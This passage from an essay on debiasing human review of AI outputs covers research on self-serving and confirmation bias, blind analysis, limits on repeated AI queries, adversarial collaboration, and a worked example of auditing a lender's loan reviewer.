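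According to Stark and Milyavsky, the business students had also read that plaintiffs' answers are typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some students may have just adjusted their guesses to allow for this difference. Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they thought was too suggestive, which may partly explain why the change was smaller in their study.

The exercise may also work less well outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study that did not reproduce the benefit among practicing lawyers in real cases, perhaps because the lawyers cared more about the outcome. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, studied 166 people advising one side of a dispute. Claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did. Jeklic tried warning them about the bias, asking them to take the other side's perspective, and having them make a second estimate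 assuming the first was wrong. These measures reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) reports on a workshop for students and practitioners who design software. Every bias measured fell significantly except confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports an existing belief.

#### Tests with an AI

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people used GPT-3.5 to answer hard questions with two options. Some of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who did got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who did not. The AI alone got 75%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all its answers would have.

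In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and translation and could check them online. Half also received AI-written questions to guide their research. This guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong.

These participants had no personal stake in the answers, so the experiments don't test motivated trust. They also read AI-written arguments instead of finding their own. Ren's students, who had to answer questions about their own reasoning, adopted ChatGPT's wrong answers less often. The extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), cites other proposals, such as showing the AI's answer later in the process or stating how uncertain it is.

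### Having to justify a decision

People may also think more carefully if they know beforehand that they might have to justify their decision. Research on older automated aids suggests that such accountability can reduce automation bias. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat proposed to test whether it also reduces selective adherence. They planned to repeat their earlier experiment, in which Dutch participants chose which teacher to dismiss, but with some participants randomly assigned to be held accountable. The abstract reports no results, so the effect on selective adherence remains an open question.

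Accountability probably makes people more even-handed only if they expect questions about errors in either direction, from someone who doesn't favor either answer. Virginia's judges answer to legislators, but mainly for releasing people who reoffend. A loan officer who answers to a manager with lending targets is instead under pressure to approve loans.

### Setting the standard before seeing the output

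All these exercises rely on people's cooperation. Someone who is deliberately arguing for one side can list the weaknesses in their case and then ignore them. Rules that limit what people can do after they see an output can restrain both that person and someone who is biased but sincere.

The construction firm could begin by deciding what would justify rejecting a forecast. Before the next forecasts arrive, the manager and head office might agree that:

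1. a forecast counts as correct if it is within one week of the actual finishing date
2. the manager may reject a forecast only by citing an error in the data or a new site inspection
3. the same rule applies to forecasts of delays and of on-time completion.

The manager can still reject the forecast for the school, but "the software doesn't understand construction" is no longer enough of a reason. A specific definition also prevents the manager from changing what "reliable" means after each forecast.

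Scientists make a similar commitment when they preregister a study, which means recording how they will analyze the data before they see the results. Some go further and use blind analysis, which hides the results until the analysis is finished. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, argued for wider use of the method, which Inside Higher Ed describes as already common in several areas of physics. It works as follows:

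1. A computer program, or a person who won't do the analysis, alters the data, for example by changing values or swapping labels.
2. The researchers use the altered data to correct mistakes in their programs and decide which measurements to exclude.
3. They commit to a final method.
4. They apply it to the real data and report the result, whatever it is.

To evaluate its forecasting system this way, the construction firm could have someone shuffle last year's finishing dates so that they no longer match the forecasts. The manager and head office could then decide how to treat canceled projects or buildings whose design changed midway, without either knowing whether a choice would make the system look better or worse.

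Two studies support this approach. In an earlier experiment by Babcock and colleagues, participants who read the accident evidence before learning which side they were on showed no self-serving bias. In Little and Nunnari's second study, learning one's side first increased the bias.

mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) raises a practical objection. Analysts often have to explore data before they know what to ask, and it is unclear how they could do this blind. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* presents blinding as a more flexible alternative to preregistration, because analysts can still develop their method while working with the data. But it requires at least two parties, one to blind the data and one to analyze them.

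Hiding an AI's verdict from a reviewer doesn't remove the reviewer's incentive to favor one answer. A loan reviewer who doesn't know what the AI decided can't check its denials more carefully than its approvals. But if the reviewer earns a bonus for each loan, they still have a reason to judge too many applicants qualified, and so may agree with the AI's wrong approvals and reverse its correct denials. The person who decides whether the AI was right should not earn such a bonus.

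### Limiting repeated questions

A person who can keep asking an AI until it gives an answer they like can get around almost any standard. The simplest remedy is to decide before asking how many times to ask and how to combine the answers.

Suppose again that each independent try has a 20% chance of giving the welcome answer, which is false. Someone who stops at the first welcome answer has a 67% chance of getting one within five tries. If they have to ask exactly five times and accept the majority answer, they get the welcome one only when the model is wrong at least three times:

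10 × 0.2^3 × 0.8^2 + 5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.058, or about 6%

The improvement will be smaller if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A strict limit on runs would also prevent people from correcting typing errors. An organization could instead allow extra runs and record each one, along with what was changed and why. Someone has to read these records, and the European bank rarely read its archive of loan officers' runs.

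### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

People who disagree about an AI can design a test together before anyone knows the result. Scientists call this adversarial collaboration, and *How scientists fool themselves* (2015), a feature in the journal *Nature*, includes work with academic rivals among the ways to reduce bias. The two sides would:

1. write down what each expects to happen
2. choose tasks and a scoring method that both consider fair
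3. agree which results would count against each side
4. appoint someone neutral to run the test and settle disputes
5. publish the result, with any remaining disagreement.

This could have prevented some of the argument over Apple's puzzles. Before seeing the scores, someone who expected the models to do well would have had good reason to check for unsolvable puzzles and tight output limits, and a skeptic could have insisted on keeping the shorter Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Both steps would have improved the test.

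Each side can still explain away a bad result. But if the skeptic has already agreed that the puzzles are fair, complaining about them afterward will be less convincing.

### A review procedure for a lender

These methods can be combined. Suppose a lender's AI makes 1,000 loan decisions a month, approving 600 applicants and denying 400. A reviewer, who earns a bonus for each loan, can accept or reverse any decision. Before the month begins, the lender writes down:

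- what income and debts make an applicant qualified, and which documents prove them
- that the AI runs once per application, with another run only if a document shows that the data were wrong
- that a computer will choose 200 approvals and 200 denials at random for a second check, after the reviewer has finished, so that the reviewer can't take special care with those cases
- what it will do if the acceptance gap is too large. In this example, if the 95% interval lies entirely above 10 points, staff without a bonus will take over the reviews.

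During the month, the system logs every run, every change to the data, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. It also records whether the reviewer opened the applicant's file before deciding. Afterward, a second reader without a bonus judges the 400 selected applications by the written standard. This reader sees neither the AI's decision nor the reviewer's. The results are:

| AI's decision | Second reader's finding | Cases | Reviewer accepted |
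| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | Correct | 180 | 171 (95%) |
| Approve | Wrong | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Deny | Correct | 160 | 128 (80%) |
| Deny | Wrong | 40 | 10 (25%) |

The reviewer accepted 187 of 200 approvals (93.5%) and 138 of 200 denials (69%), a difference of 24.5 points. But the denials were wrong twice as often, so even an impartial reviewer should have accepted fewer of them. To allow for this, the lender compares correct approvals with correct denials (95% − 80% = 15 points) and wrong approvals with wrong denials (80% − 25% = 55 points). Since 85% of all the sampled decisions were correct, it weights the two differences accordingly:

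acceptance gap = 0.85 × 15 + 0.15 × 55 = 21 points

The 95% interval runs from about 14 to 28 points, so the lender moves the reviews to other staff, as it had decided in advance.

The random sample also lets the lender estimate errors among all 1,000 decisions, without the untestable assumptions that Begg and Greenes's correction can require. Each sampled approval represents three approvals, and each sampled denial represents two. The AI therefore made about 60 wrong approvals and 80 wrong denials, or 140 errors. The reviewer corrected about 72 of these but reversed about 91 correct decisions, which left 159 errors. If the lender had counted every reversal as a corrected AI mistake, it would have credited the reviewer with 163 corrections.

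The gap may come from bias caused by the bonus, or from the reviewer's sincere belief that a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval. To find out, the lender could suspend the bonus for randomly chosen reviewers and compare their acceptance gap with that of the others. If the gap is much smaller without the bonus, the bonus probably caused the difference.

### Costs and objections

Random checks use time on cases that are probably fine. If each second reading takes half an hour, the lender's 400 readings take 200 hours a month. Checking only 100 applications would take 50 hours, but the interval around a 21-point gap would then run from about 7 to 35 points. A sample that small can reveal a large bias but not a small one. The lender can also check risky cases more often, as long as it chooses randomly within each group and estimates each group's errors separately.

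The person affected by a decision often can't be blinded. A defendant knows which risk score would lead to release, and a homeowner knows which verdict would pay for the repairs. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real accident know from the start which side they are on. This is one reason they favored listing weaknesses, which people can do after they know their side. Another option is to have someone else judge the AI's accuracy, while the affected person keeps the right to appeal and to provide information that only they have.

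Rules fixed in advance can also be wrong. A new kind of fraud might fool the AI in a way the lender's written standard doesn't cover, and a reviewer who notices should be able to act. The lender could allow such exceptions but log them separately and have the second reader examine all of them.

Auditors have interests too. The lender's second reader may not want to embarrass a colleague, and an outside firm may hope for another contract. Audits required by law, such as those in Illinois from 2028, don't remove this problem if the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor hired by the company's critics may have the opposite bias. The lender could let a consumer group and its own management each appoint a reader, and send cases on which the readers disagree to a third person both sides accept. It could also mix in some old applications that outside experts have already judged, without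 telling the readers which ones. A reader who repeatedly gets these wrong in the same direction is either biased or applying a different standard.
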